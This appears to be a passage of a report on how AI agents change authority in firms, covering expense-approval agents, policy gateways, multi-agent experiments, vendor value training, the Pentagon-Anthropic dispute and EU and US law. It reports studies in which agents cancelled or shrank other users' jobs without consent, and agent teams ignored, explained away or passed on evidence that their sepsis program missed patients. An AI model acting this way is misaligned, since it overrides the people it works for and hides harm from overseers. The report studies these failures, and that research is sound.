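Xu and colleagues' model fits the employment studies best. It predicts that firms which automate junior work will at first want fewer, more skilled juniors and will still need their experts, roughly as Brynjolfsson, Hosseini and others found. But those findings came out before the current version of the model, which Xu and colleagues present partly as an explanation of them. The model also predicts that the span of control will narrow at first and widen later, and the widening would be a real test. The fall in managerial openings might be an early sign of widening, but it came within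 a year of ChatGPT's release, when the model would predict narrowing.

Some evidence also supports Ide and Talamàs's distinction between AI that works alone and AI that advises. In a customer-support centre, an AI assistant made less skilled workers considerably more productive and did little for experienced ones, as their model would predict for AI that only advises. The decline in entry-level openings fits their account of AI that works alone. However, their model ties these effects to how much the AI knows relative to each worker, which none of the studies measured.

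Bloom and colleagues predict that the machine they model would leave juniors with fewer problems to settle and seniors with the same number. The fall in junior jobs is consistent with this, but the prediction is about the share of problems each person settles, and there are no figures on that. Nobody has tested Dogan and colleagues' prediction of centralization on generative AI. A test would need to compare firms where AI does different amounts of the work and check whether division managers have lost authority over budget or product decisions where it does more.

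Most of the measurements also come from early generative AI. The job-advertisement study ends in November 2023, and the assistant in the 42-team trial answered questions but didn't carry out multi-step tasks. AI agents that can complete long tasks alone raise the question of authority much more directly, but the evidence on them so far is mostly companies' own accounts.

*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a planned experiment, comes closer to the question. Registered by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford and scheduled to run from July 2026 to February 2027, it assigns people to work alone or in teams, with or without AI. It will record how often they consult teammates and supervisors, and at what stage of the work. If people with AI consult their supervisors less, they may be making more decisions themselves, as Garicano's model predicts when a technology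 makes knowledge easier to acquire. But they might also ask less because they accept whatever the AI suggests, in which case supervisors would lose decisions without workers gaining them.

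## Who configures and supplies AI agents

An AI agent that approves refunds or purchases works within settings that people choose, including its goal, the data it can see, its spending limit, the cases it passes to a person, the model it runs on and what it records. The people who work with the agent every day often control few of these settings, and an outside vendor controls some.

### An agent that approves expenses

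Ramp, an American seller of corporate cards and expense software, offers an agent that checks employees' spending against their employer's rules. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent recommends whether to approve each card payment or reimbursement claim, reject it, or send it to a person for review. It can also approve an expense by itself if the customer's workflow allows that.

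| Setting | Who controls it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The firm's administrators, probably in finance | They publish a written policy for the agent and can add notes that only they and the agent see |
| Data access | Mostly Ramp | The agent sees receipts, trip details, job roles and recent spending, but not employees' bank accounts |
| Spending limit | Administrators | They might let the agent approve anything within policy under $1,000 |
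| Escalation | Administrators and Ramp | Administrators choose who handles exceptions; Ramp designed the agent to pass on unclear cases |
| Model | Ramp | OpenAI supplies the technology |
| Logs | Ramp | They record the agent's reasons, the version of the policy and any override |
| Final say | Reviewers, such as line managers | They can reverse any of the agent's decisions |

A vendor's default settings can determine whether an AI agent has any authority. According to Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent*, the agent may already be approving expenses for a new customer that keeps the standard workflow. This can happen without anyone at the firm deciding to delegate approvals.

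Ramp's marketing piece *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* gives an example of authority moving. An employee claims for a flight that includes a seat upgrade. One reviewer approves it, another rejects it, and a third approves it to clear the queue. The controller, a senior accountant, then adds a rule allowing upgrades under $200 for certain roles, with a private note limiting them to vice-presidents and above. The agent then applies the rule to everyone. The controller has taken over the small decisions that the reviewers used to make, much as the people who wrote the baking rules did at Mrs. Fields.

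A line manager who dislikes the rule can still approve the upgrade. The manager can also propose an edit to the rule, but only an administrator can change it, according to Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review*. Employees have even less influence. They can't see the agent's assessments, and Ramp doesn't notify them when the agent's policy changes. They can text questions to Ramp, but it answers from a separate handbook that the firm has to update by hand, so an employee could follow an outdated answer and have the claim rejected.

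Ramp says early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% while accuracy stayed above 99%, but it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. At a firm that had manually reviewed 1,000 expenses a month, that cut would leave 850 that no person reviews. If the agent decides 1% of those wrongly, it makes eight or nine mistakes a month. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* gives reviewers "final authority" over these decisions too, but reviewers would have to go looking for the mistakes. For most expenses, real authority belongs to whoever wrote the policy and to the model that interprets it.

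### Limits outside the model

A model can misread a written policy, so a firm that builds its own agents can instead enforce limits with ordinary code that sits between the agent and the software it uses. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway of this kind from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Developers write the rules, and the gateway checks each of the agent's requests against them before the request reaches a tool such as a payment system. Amazon made the feature generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

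AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule for a refund tool. The rule is meant to let only a user called John process refunds, of $500 or less. The code permits amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This is a mistake in a teaching example, but a manager who had agreed to a $500 limit would have to read the code to notice it. The developer settles such details, as an ERP team does when it fills in approval limits.

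*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). A refund agent with a $500 cap has little authority but may have complete autonomy below the cap. Trumpler and colleagues tested a measure of autonomy in a simulated beer supply chain. More autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and hurt those nearest, so a firm probably shouldn't give all its agents the same level of autonomy.

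Few firms seem to have a single record of what their agents may do. Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, proposes an organization chart that shows which people and agents can use each system, spend from each budget and make each decision. The chart would change as the firm added or retired agents, or as agents built others. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Cheek has built a prototype but hasn't found a company that uses such a chart. Cheek wants heads of human resources to run the chart, which would give them a say in matters that now belong to finance or IT.

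### One agent each or one shared agent

A firm also has to choose whether each employee gets an agent or several employees share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 invented scenarios where users compete for something scarce. The separate agents could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study.

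| What the users share | Measure of success | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

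In a fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booking. The shared agent followed one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With the group orders, the agent that checked out had nearly always received the request but hadn't yet read it in a third to a half of cases.

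Some agents also took decisions away from other users. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank colleagues' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Giving every employee a personal agent may not decentralize decisions, because the outcome can depend on whose agent most readily cancels other people's work.

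A shared agent centralizes decisions about whose work waits. In these tests, the agent inferred priorities from what users said about deadlines and consequences. Real employees would have a reason to exaggerate both. A firm would probably respond by writing the priorities into the agent's instructions, which would give whoever wrote them authority over every user.

Firms may not have to give up personal agents, because better instructions closed some of the gaps. On Opus 5, clinic agents succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the shared agent, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to maximize the value of the finished work. When the instructions also said to rank jobs by value, the teams of four and eight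 beat the shared agent. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. The problem there was unread messages, so blocking checkout until the agent had read them worked much better.

### When no agent is responsible

In the second study the agents all worked towards the same goals, so rivalry between users can't explain what went wrong. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

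Nobody can meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and spending $500 on each of the other 73 averages $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost, and teams favoured safety less than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

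Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so discovered less often that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers then compared arrangements with and without adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

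| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Extra cases left after allowing for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole program's safety and had permission to change anyone's code. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Its effect alone was modest and varied between models. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work. An agent apparently needed both responsibility for safety and permission to act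 on it, like an ERP process owner whose responsibility and authority extend across departments.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the lead was also an agent, so the experiment doesn't show what a human lead would achieve. It gives firms a reason to test a team of agents as a team, since the single agent's results didn't reliably predict the team's.

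### Proposing the options while a person signs

Many firms still require a person to sign off on important decisions. If an agent reads 40 supplier bids and shows a manager the best three, she has formal authority over the contract and can choose any of the three. But the agent has already rejected the other 37, and she can't restore a bid she hasn't seen. The agent therefore has much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

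An AI agent's recommendations depend partly on its vendor. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title term for the range of recommendations a model can produce after its vendor has trained it to follow certain values. A firm can change the model's recommendations within this range by rewording its instructions, but it can't widen the range.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing and monitor the contamination or stop and find the source. One option in each dilemma matched the values that vendors train for, such as safety in the contamination example. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal means that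 a model preferred the option matching the vendors' values under neutral wording and the other option under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first preferred the vendor-favoured option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before value training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| The same model after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

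The first two rows are the best evidence, because they compare the same model before and after training. Training also changed which group the model favoured, but did not make it more balanced. When asked to rank five groups in decisions such as cutting costs, the untrained Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%.

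Park also calculates how hard a preference is to reverse. If a model picks its favoured option with probability *p*, the smallest shift that makes it indifferent is

½·ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*)))

This is zero when *p* is 0.5, about 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. If the vendor's training allows less movement than that, no wording will change the recommendation. A firm can estimate *p* by asking the model repeatedly, but it can't observe how much movement the training allows. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning that when a model always gives the same answer, it may be impossible to change that answer through wording. Among the trained Llama's dilemmas, reversals became rarer as the threshold rose, though some of Park's groups contained only two or three dilemmas.

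These tests are limited evidence about authority in firms. Park tested models, not managers, so the results don't show how often a manager would notice or resist a one-sided recommendation. The prompts were only a few sentences long, and a firm that supplied its full policy might shift the models' recommendations more. A firm may also want a rigid model. Neither commercial model ever reversed on physical safety or honesty, and many boards would be glad of that. The two differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. On those questions, a purchasing department that picks a vendor also picks, probably without meaning to, how the advice its managers get will lean.

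### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most customers accept a vendor's limits without comment, but the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude, which it began using in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a little-known site that draws on the court's opinion, describes the dispute. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

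The government argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to limit lawful military operations. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as writing that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". The government also argues that the maker trains the model and can influence it in ways the customer can't inspect. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges seemed to accept that unpredictable software from a vendor the department didn't trust could count as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

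Anthropic replies that it refused a contract term and did nothing hostile. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, in its petition of 13 October, the company argues that the government's reading would give the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires.

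The courts have split. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the department had kept negotiating with it afterwards. Her case concerns a parallel designation under a different law (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*), so neither ruling cancels the other.

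Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

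Anthropic's contract gave it formal authority over two kinds of use and left other decisions to the military. Training the model might also give Anthropic some real authority over those other decisions, as the Pentagon feared, but Lin's ruling suggests that the Pentagon had no evidence of Anthropic abusing that position. An ordinary firm that objects to a vendor's terms can't label the vendor a security risk, as the Pentagon did, but it can negotiate, switch vendors or run an open model itself. Each option becomes harder once the firm's agents depend on one supplier, and even the Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude.

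### What the law requires

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand that a human reconsider it. Having a person sign off on the decision doesn't necessarily exempt a firm, because the EU's Court of Justice has in effect looked at who holds real authority. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

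The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, which include screening job applicants and scoring credit. Vendors must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also keep the system logs under their control for at least six months, which may exclude some logs that a vendor holds. An agent that approves expenses probably falls outside the high-risk class, unless the firm also uses it to judge employees' conduct.

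The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

American law varies by state. California's privacy regulations give businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, until 1 January 2027 to tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved in the decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

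California's test describes real authority fairly well, but it is hard to check from outside the firm. Override logs don't show why a person accepted a recommendation, so a regulator would also need to know how much time loan officers had for each case and what happened to those who disagreed with the agent.
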